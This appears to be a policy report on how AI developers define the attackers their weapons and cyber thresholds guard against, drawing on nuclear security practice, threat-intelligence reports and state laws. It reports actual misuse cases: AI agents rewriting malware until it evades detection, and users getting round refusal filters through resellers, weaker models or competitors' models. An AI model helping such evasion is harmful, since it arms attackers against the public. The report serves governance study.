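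Scoring a document doesn't measure how well a company applies it. METR has examined that more directly for Anthropic's threshold on automated AI research. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion.

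Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning, whereas Anthropic had concluded that they had not. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition in April and again on 8 July, a week before the report's cutoff date for models. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

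This disagreement is a good argument for outside review, since a well-informed outsider read the threshold differently from the company that wrote it. METR didn't review the weapons thresholds. The outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly addressed the quality of the evidence rather than the choice of attacker.

Anthropic's policy does not require an external review when a model crosses a weapons threshold. It requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. It had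 not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should for the next one.

### Speed, expertise and self-interest

Developers have good reasons to want control of their thresholds, since they see new models first and can correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic replaced its February wording after three months. The NRC took more than five years to put the lessons of September 11 into a public rule, though it sent operators secret orders sooner. A threshold that every useful model crosses also can't be used to identify which models need stronger protection, so Anthropic was right to look for a better phrase if "significantly help" had come to include ordinary gains in a scientist's productivity.

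The need for speed applies mostly to the model, though. A laboratory's newest model may be out of date within months, but the number of science graduates, the budgets of terrorist groups and the staffing of state weapons programmes change much more slowly. A developer could revise its tests for every model and leave the description of the attacker alone for a year or more. The argument from expertise also applies mostly to the model, since knowing a lot about language models doesn't make someone an expert on people who want to build weapons.

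Developers have an incentive to narrow the profile. A developer that finds its model over a threshold may face delay, expense or embarrassment, and it can avoid all three by concluding that the threshold was badly worded. There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed its wording for this reason. But the uplift it reported for Claude Mythos 5 in June, a month after the change, was very close to the help described in the February text, and the company didn't have to decide whether the model met the rest of that text.

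People inside a company can also overlook attackers unintentionally. Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. The Next Web reported that many of the firms that supplied these people could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's lower threshold. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. It admitted that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it changed its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, but an independent author of the profile might have asked earlier who could use the models without filters.

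A company's description of its assumed attackers, though chosen for its own use, can influence what lawmakers regard as normal. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that developers' frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic writes in its policy that, ideally, third parties rather than developers would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Auditors and embedded evaluators could check whether a model had crossed a threshold, but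 the developer would still set that threshold unless the law assigned the job to someone else. In the meantime, a developer that rewrites a profile could rate its next model under both the old and the new wording to show readers whether the change affected the result.

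## What developers report about actual misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish threat intelligence (information on the identity, intentions and methods of actual attackers) about the misuse of their models. The NRC uses this kind of information to write the DBT, so these reports are an obvious source for the attacker profiles too.

### Who writes the reports

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse of the company's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team gets its leads from automated detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside intelligence partners and public sources. It tries to establish what the users were doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are. Anthropic bans the accounts and sometimes shares its findings with governments. It published threat reports in March, August and November 2025.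 Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers December 2025 to August 2026.

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024. It compares suspicious activity with outside intelligence to identify known attackers and hijacked accounts, according to its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Some of its recent reports are narrower than the earlier ones. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) contains ten cases, while *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) contains one.

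The Google Threat Intelligence Group reports roughly every quarter. According to CyberInsider, its reports combine what Google detects on its own platforms with its tracking of known attackers and the work of Mandiant, Google's business that investigates break-ins. Google can therefore describe attacks that used another company's AI. The September 2026 edition describes a criminal who used AI agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The latest edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, finds that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

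Microsoft's annual report covers computer security in general, including state hackers and ordinary crime. In the latest edition, for the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) concludes that AI has compressed the "security cycle from days to minutes". The report also describes how attackers automate ransomware (Geller, 2026, *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*).

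### Spies, students and criminals

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state. They tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did most of the work. AI CERTs, a certification company, says Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but adds that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation.

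By September 2026, Anthropic had seen this way of working spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One attacker was a Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The operator targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. The operator used AI at every stage, from choosing victims to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it.

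Another espionage operation involved at least two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations and took students' personal data from an education company. Its AI agents kept looking for unknown software flaws while the group's members were away, and in one month they identified more than a dozen possible flaws.

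In a third case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist ran the attacks for a month on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the AI. The activist took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from one company that supplies software to political campaigns.

Anthropic's best example of a low-skilled criminal comes from an older report, published in August 2025. It describes someone who sold ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 a package and apparently could not have made it work without Claude. The same report describes an extortionist who attacked at least 17 organisations. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), that person used Claude to automate almost every step and let it decide which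 data to steal and how much ransom to demand.

### Two propaganda campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes one influence campaign from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake research centre there and hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Those employees seem to have written much of the published research themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, but also to forge some leaked documents.

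In those progress reports, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on the nationalist's supporters. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

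The Iranian campaign, which OpenAI thinks a commercial firm may have run for a client, used the names of seven invented journalists to publish or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. The campaign's social media comments attracted little attention.

AI probably made more difference to the Iranians than to the Russians. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians used it as a shortcut, whereas it helped the Iranians write articles that genuine outlets would accept. Overall, OpenAI judged that both campaigns closely resembled those run before AI.

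### Weapons cases

Until recently, none of these companies had published a case of possible biological weapons work. Anthropic published five in a September 2026 report, which it believes is the first such disclosure by any private company. All five cases concern working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. The company was suspicious because the research could also serve a weapons programme, and because the scientists or their suppliers had evaded Anthropic's controls.

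In the first case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military institute to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The platform's developer responded by sending refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

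The second case involved a researcher who spent several weeks and thousands of messages on plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had turned to Anthropic's weakest models because of the filters on its stronger ones, and Anthropic judged that the help the weakest models gave was mainly clerical. In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour.

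The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the filter hardly intervened. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the filter to keep novices from making known weapons. These users were trained scientists designing new molecules, so they didn't match the attacker profile behind the filter. Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate good from bad uses of such research, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

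Anthropic also published six cases about conventional weapons. In one, a cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small software team to write code for a guided rocket. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. In the four cases that involved weapons design, the users already had the hardware and relevant expertise, and Claude mostly supplied software.

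### Where these people fit in the thresholds

| Actor | Skill and backing | Closest profile | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian state-linked hackers | Professional, with state support | None | OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds name no attacker, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold |
| Hunan students | Computing undergraduates, one with security experience | Magic's talented computer science undergraduate | Several people, with no known budget |
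| Lone activist | One person with stolen computing power | None | No profile covers stolen resources |
| Ransomware seller | Little skill without AI | A "novice", by analogy | Developers use the term for biology and chemistry |
| Influence operators | Paid staff or contractors | None | The profiles concern weapons and cyber attacks |
| Yemeni rocket cell | Engineers with their own hardware | None | The profiles don't cover conventional weapons |
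| Scientists in the biological cases | Research training, often with state support and laboratory access | Anthropic's "well-resourced team" or Meta's highly skilled groups | Intent unknown, and some worked on parts of a problem that might never lead to a weapon |

None of the people in the biological cases resembles the science graduate in Anthropic's lower threshold or OpenAI's novice. But this doesn't show that novices aren't trying, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable. A beginner who openly asks for a weapon is easy to block and makes an uninteresting case study. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated.

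The cases raise the question of whether Anthropic's upper threshold fits users like these. Until February 2026 it named state programmes, a description that fits several of these scientists' employers well. The current wording, which dates from May, describes a well-funded team that lacks a world-leading expert. Anthropic also banned accounts in at least three of the five biological cases that month. A state laboratory can still count as a well-funded team, but the cases give no sign that these scientists lacked such an expert. They wanted help with planning, data analysis and paperwork, which a model could speed up without replacing anyone.

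One criminal group does resemble attackers in an existing description, the cybercrime syndicates in the third of RAND's categories of people who steal models. These Russian-speaking thieves targeted about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model through the companies' access keys, but they never got it.

Education may be the wrong trait to include in a cyber attacker's profile. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that what now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how well they coordinate AI agents. None of the developers' profiles mentions this ability, although Zhang's proposed scale for skill with AI comes close. In biology, training probably still matters more, because someone has to do the laboratory work.

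### Official figures from autumn 2026

Public authorities learn about attacks from the victims, whichever model the attacker used. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

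Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

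The Japanese figure is closer to an attack rate than anything the developers publish, because it covers a whole country over a fixed period. But it counts breaches rather than attempts, so either weaker defences or more frequent attacks could raise it. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the figure doesn't separate those from the rest.

Even so, a rise of this size is hard to explain if attackers try about as often as before and only succeed more often. If the number of attempts had stayed the same, the chance of success would have had to rise more than sevenfold within months. For cyber attacks, a developer that tracks only what its model can do is probably missing a large, recent change.

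### Why the number of banned accounts isn't an attack rate

Estimating an attack rate from the 832 banned accounts requires knowing what share of attackers' accounts Anthropic caught. Attackers used about 1,700 accounts that year if it caught half of them, and more than 16,000 if it caught one in twenty. Anthropic doesn't give the share and probably can't know it. A higher count next year could mean more attackers, better detection or a change in the rules.

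An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. Anthropic traced 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units, and in the biological cases a single reseller's account served more than a dozen customers. When attackers use stolen keys, their activity appears under an innocent customer's name. Anthropic also agrees not to keep some customers' conversations, and the platform for virus researchers used a service with such an agreement to hide its content.

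The 832 accounts at least show what attackers wanted. Of these, 67.3%, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The longer case studies are less representative, because Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel examples.

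In one case, Anthropic did start from a defined group. It examined 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served military purposes. If Anthropic repeated this search every few months with the same method and published the results, outsiders could see a trend, which they can't see from selected cases.

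A developer also can't see what attackers do with someone else's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without an account, and the British agency found that some of the autumn attacks used such models.

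OpenAI accepts that "No single lab will have the full picture." The six members of the Frontier Model Forum partly address this through a private agreement to share information on threats, which the Forum's director described to Congress in June. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) also names state-linked groups and low-skilled criminals as current users of frontier models. Even with this agreement, none of the six members can see what people do with a model after downloading it to run on their own computers.

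The cases also provide little evidence about the most capable models, for which the thresholds matter most. The misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic credits those models' safeguards with limiting harmful cyber work, but restricted access to Mythos and undetected misuse could also help explain the result.

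The reports also do not measure uplift the way a trial does. Anthropic tries to judge how much faster, more widely and more deeply an attacker could work with AI, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. The Hunan students might have found several of the same flaws on their own, but more slowly.

### From cases to thresholds

So far, the findings have mainly changed safeguards. After the study of banned accounts, Anthropic updated its filters to detect the highest-risk attackers, and it recently added filters for powerful explosives and weapons development. Anthropic can make these changes quickly and without a board vote.

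There is much less evidence that reported misuse has affected the thresholds. Anthropic didn't cite a misuse case as a reason for its May revision, and OpenAI didn't cite one for its August rewrite. Google now publishes threat intelligence more often than the NRC reviews its DBT, but Google's critical level for chemical and biological weapons still describes the attacker only by their resources.

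OpenAI argues that unprecedented harms may still warrant safeguards. This is a good reason not to rely on this record for engineered epidemics, but a weaker reason to leave the attacker out of a cyber threshold, because companies have evidence of cyber misuse from hundreds of banned accounts and many investigated break-ins.

Even for epidemics, the argument applies more to how often attacks succeed than to who might attempt them. The NRC, which also had few cases, drew on what potential attackers had discussed and trained for. Anthropic's biological cases could be used the same way, even if they don't prove that anyone meant harm. They would support assuming another kind of attacker besides the novice and the funded team: a trained scientist in a state-supported laboratory who reaches the model through a reseller and switches to a competitor's model when it refuses.

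## Threat information that developers do not have

Whoever writes a design basis threat can ask intelligence agencies who has planned an attack, who has tried one and who has been buying suspicious equipment. An AI developer mainly knows about its own users and what is in public court records and research databases. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) expects that knowledge of how hostile groups try to get dangerous AI capabilities will stay "locked behind highly classified walls".

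### Intentions, failures, purchases and other models

Intelligence agencies sometimes learn that a group wanted a weapon but gave up. If an agency heard that two trained chemists had dropped a plan because neither understood biology, developers would have a reason to add an attacker skilled in the wrong field to those they assume. Secret reporting could also narrow estimates of the attack rate. For ricin, some of the specialists Righetti consulted put the number of would-be attackers at more than thirty times the number of publicly known incidents. Officials with access to the case files might be able to say which figure is the better guide to the attack rate.

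Failed and foiled plots show where attackers get stuck. Some end in a public trial, but others collapse unnoticed or end when the police quietly step in. If most plotters failed because they had no laboratory, an attacker profile should specify equipment, and a model that only explains theory would add little risk. If most failed because they made a mistake and couldn't find it, a model that helps with troubleshooting would add more risk.

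How the police found them also matters. Someone who has to ask acquaintances for help may end up asking an informant. A model that answers the same questions removes that risk for the plotter, even if its answers are no better than an acquaintance's. A test of how much the model improves the plotter's work would not measure this effect.

Suppliers, customs officers and export-licensing offices see orders that don't fit the buyer, and these orders could correct a profile's assumptions about money and equipment. Suspicious orders worth millions of dollars would support the assumption of a well-funded team in Anthropic's upper threshold, while small orders by university employees would point to a poorer attacker with a well-equipped workplace. The time between a plotter's first order and arrest would also give a rough idea of how long attackers prepare, and so of how quickly a developer must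 repair a broken safeguard.

Finally, developers do not know what attackers do with other companies' models. In April 2026, OpenAI said it wanted to work with governments to confirm that attackers already use several models, accounts and platforms at once. Police who seize a laptop can look for every model on it, including downloaded ones. If suspects did most of their work on a downloaded model, developers would have to include that model in the baseline and assume that attackers go elsewhere when refused.

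An invented example shows how much these gaps can distort a profile. In one year, a developer bans ten beginners and two trained scientists for trying to make a weapon. Over the same period, police investigate ten other beginners and thirty other scientists, who all used downloaded models. From its own records, the developer would conclude that beginners outnumber scientists five to one, but the combined records include 20 beginners and 32 scientists.

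### A way round nuclear secrecy

OpenAI treats nuclear weapons as a "research category", an area it studies but has not set a threshold for. According to OpenAI, much of the information and expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". Without that information, a company's staff can't reliably tell which of a model's answers would help an attacker, or how skilled the attacker would have to be to use them. If a model became able to give meaningful help, OpenAI says it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

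Anthropic has partly worked around this problem. Since 2024 it has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge and drew up a list of warning signs that they could share with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, announced in August 2025, that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

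This worked because engineers can use a warning sign without knowing the secret behind it. Officials could describe an attacker in the same way. They might tell a developer to assume someone with laboratory access and nine months to prepare, without revealing which case suggested this. But the nuclear list covers dangerous conversations, not the people who have them. The nuclear agency also had the advantage of already knowing how the weapons work. In biology, much of the science is public, and it is harder to find out who wants to misuse it.

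### What passes through the existing channels

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It also leads the TRAINS task force, which includes experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. An expert with a security clearance could use classified information about attackers to decide what to test. The developer might then learn its model's results but not which attackers the tester had in mind.

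CAISI may also miss the most capable models. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that CAISI's agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. Developers usually deploy their strongest models internally first, and sometimes never release them.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests developers' models. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it increased the institute's focus on security threats such as chemical and biological weapons and named the defence ministry's science laboratory as a partner. It isn't public how much intelligence reaches developers through either institute's tests.

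The Frontier Model Forum's member companies share information about technical vulnerabilities, threats and high-risk capabilities under a March 2025 agreement, according to the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). This could help one company recognise an attacker whom another has just banned, but it doesn't give either company access to police files or intercepted messages.

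A government channel has been slower to appear. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the centres other industries use to exchange warnings about attacks. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the national cyber director's office, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described the centre as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Meanwhile, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, had argued for using existing bodies in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

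The government has since started several other efforts, mostly about cyber attacks or the security of AI companies themselves:

- A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The aim is to help secure advanced AI technology, partly by sharing threat intelligence, according to Mondaq.
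- In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).
- On 12 November, an AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

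These efforts have weak institutional support. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which leads the government's cybersecurity work with industry, was "nowhere to be seen" in the White House's latest AI security project. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was again close to expiring in November. Mitch and colleagues had urged Congress to renew it and make clear that it covers AI companies.

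Information sharing is even less developed for biology. Hersman writes that government and industry have no ready-made mechanism for sharing information about biological misuse, and that the relevant intelligence is especially sensitive. Even for cyber attacks, the two sides can lack agreed facts, as a dispute in June showed. On 12 June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the government had acted over a narrow jailbreak that didn't work on most questions. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the lack of standard procedures and a shared factual basis, which left both sides improvising the rules.

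### From sharing information to writing the description

The US government has decided to set one AI threshold in secret. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers may submit models for review up to 30 days before a wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

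This takes the decision away from the company that built the model, just as the NRC, rather than the plant operator, sets the design basis threat. But the judgement is about the model, so a developer could learn that its model had crossed the line without learning which attackers worried the NSA. It would then not know whom its safeguards must stop.

Other proposals would give developers more of that information. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to combine classified intelligence with what CAISI learns from industry, and send warnings to companies at suitable classification levels. OpenAI asks for something closer to an agreed attacker description, though only for cyber attacks. It wants a threat model shared with governments to guide decisions about access, safeguards and monitoring.

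Mitch and colleagues describe two ways for the government to share secret information with a company. It can give some employees security clearances, which allows detailed discussion, but those employees can't tell most of their colleagues what they learn. Or it can write a "tearline", a version of a secret report that leaves out the sources. In their example, an intelligence agency sends a tearline about an attack to a lead agency, which passes it to the AI companies. The companies check their systems and report back, even if they find nothing, and the lead agency sends the combined, anonymized answers to the intelligence agencies.

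The same method would suit an attacker profile. As an invented example, a tearline could tell developers to assume the following:

> The attackers are one to four people, at least one of whom has a master's degree in a life science. They have part-time access to a university laboratory, up to $50,000, and a year to prepare. They use several accounts and at least two companies' models.

This profile is more specific than most that developers now publish, and it doesn't describe a route to a weapon. A secret annex could contain the cases it is based on and an estimate of how many such groups exist.

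The government could write this description itself or review one that a company had written. Review would be quicker, because officials would only have to compare the draft with their intelligence and say where it was too weak. But companies could ignore this advice unless the law required them to follow it. If the government wrote the description, it could hold every developer to the same one, but it would need the staff and the legal power to keep it up to date.

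RAND's study of other industries shows why that power matters. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemical facilities, to learn how to protect AI companies from theft and sabotage. Several of their lessons also apply to misuse. In the nuclear and chemical industries, as with AI misuse, a security failure could do most of its harm to people outside the company, so companies had too little reason to spend money on prevention.

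The chemical programme shows that official security standards need upkeep. It set 18 security goals and let each facility decide how to meet them, subject to government approval. A review published in 2020 found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and that some facilities no longer found it relevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government could no longer enforce it. An official attacker profile could also become outdated or lapse unless the law required regular reviews, like the NRC's yearly threat assessment for the design basis threat.

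Mitch and colleagues also found that companies often fail to meet standards when they check themselves. The Pentagon at first let contractors declare that they complied with its cybersecurity rules, but 2019 audits of a sample of contractors found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. A government-written profile would therefore achieve little if the developer alone judged whether its safeguards could stop the attacker.

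### Secrecy, ignorance and borders

One objection to a government profile of the attacker is that it might be secret, so critics couldn't challenge it as they challenged Anthropic's change of attacker in May. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, published the opposite view, that governments must rely on "extremely sensitive, secret, carefully guarded research" into the worst that attackers could do. The sensitivity of that research is a good reason to hide routes to a weapon and intelligence sources, but the government could still publish the attacker's assumed education, budget and timetable.

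More seriously, the agencies may not know enough. Biological plots are rare, and an agency without an informant in a group may know no more about it than a developer does. The Center for a New American Security (2025) says that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. Mitch and colleagues' interviewees complained that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. One thought that agencies sent too many technical details that companies could find themselves, and too few of the broad assessments that executives need. In a 2019 survey of security staff, fewer than one in five named a government programme as their main source of threat information.

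Agencies can also be confidently wrong, as American intelligence was in 2002 when it concluded that Iraq had biological weapons. If one developer assumes the wrong attacker, another may choose better, but an error in an official profile could mislead all of them. Developers should therefore be free to assume a stronger attacker than the official one. Agencies should also state how good their evidence is for each attribute in the profile. Saying where they have no reporting would be useful, because developers could then stop treating the absence of known cases as reassurance.

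The case for official involvement holds even if the agencies' knowledge is incomplete, because they know some things about people that developers can't find out. Even a poor intelligence file could show that an attacker profile had left out a group that had already attempted an attack. Developers know more than the agencies about what their models can do and what users ask.

National borders are a harder problem, because a nuclear plant answers to one government while a developer sells the same model in many countries. An American threat profile might give too little weight to groups that threaten Kenya or Indonesia. Foreign developers may also be unwilling to accept a profile from Washington, or unable to see the classified part. The Hoover Institution has published an argument for an allied system of threat assessment rather than a purely American one. One sign of industry interest in this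 is that OpenAI briefed US agencies and members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, on a cybersecurity product in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

Allies could agree on a minimum set of assumed attackers and let each government add others. A developer with one global product would then have to design its safeguards against all of them. For example, if one country's profile described a lone graduate with a year to prepare and another's described a team with a laboratory but only three months, the safeguards would have to stop both.

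Governments also have their own interests, and may not want to list an ally's weapons programme, or their own, among the attackers a developer must stop. Hersman thinks the government's handling of the June dispute seemed "punitive and arbitrary" and damaged trust on both sides. A company that suspects officials of using the profile to pressure it will be less willing to tell them what its users are doing, and officials need that information to keep the profile accurate.

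## Laws that define catastrophe by its outcome

Lawmakers in California and New York have described the result they want to prevent, in numbers of casualties and dollars, but have not given AI developers an official attacker profile. The European Union's legal definition also concerns effects, but has no figures. The EU's code of practice describes an attacker who steals a model, not one who misuses it as a customer.

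### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The definition of "catastrophic risk" in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) combines six elements:

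| Element | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A "foreseeable and material risk" | Any figure for the probability |
| Developer's activity | Developing, storing, using or deploying the model | Little |
| Causation | The activity will "materially contribute" to the harm | How big a contribution is material |
| Harm | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Which injuries are serious |
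| Grouping | A "single incident" | When several attacks count as one |
| Route | The model gives expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control | Who gets the assistance, and how much oversight is meaningful |

"Expert-level assistance" describes the help but doesn't specify who receives it. The recipient could be a first-year student, a professor of virology, or a group of any size or budget.

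California's law exempts only the US federal government, whose lawful activity can't count as a catastrophic risk. A foreign weapons programme that used an AI model would count. American nuclear plants have almost the opposite exemption, since their operators don't have to defend against enemies of the United States.

Another exclusion sets a baseline by leaving out information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's model gives the same answer, which removes one cause of the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum. But the exclusion covers only information. Advice on why one person's experiment failed would still count, because it probably has no public equivalent.

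The cyber route covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. The state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic described in November 2025 chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did most of the work. That probably counts as meaningful oversight, so a similar operation could cause billions of dollars in damage and still fall outside the definition. An attack in which the hacker gave the model a goal and then left it alone would be more likely to fall inside, even if it did the same damage.

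The phrase "single incident" raises the problem the NRC had with the September 11 attacks, which officials counted as either one attack or four. The anthrax letters of 2001 went out in more than one batch. Had one batch killed 40 people and another 20, the deaths would have passed the threshold of 50 only if both batches counted as the same incident.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid anyone to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called this "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

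From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It doesn't have to do so for the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York's copy and the EU's broader wording

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described the result as a state-led approach "in the absence of federal legislation".

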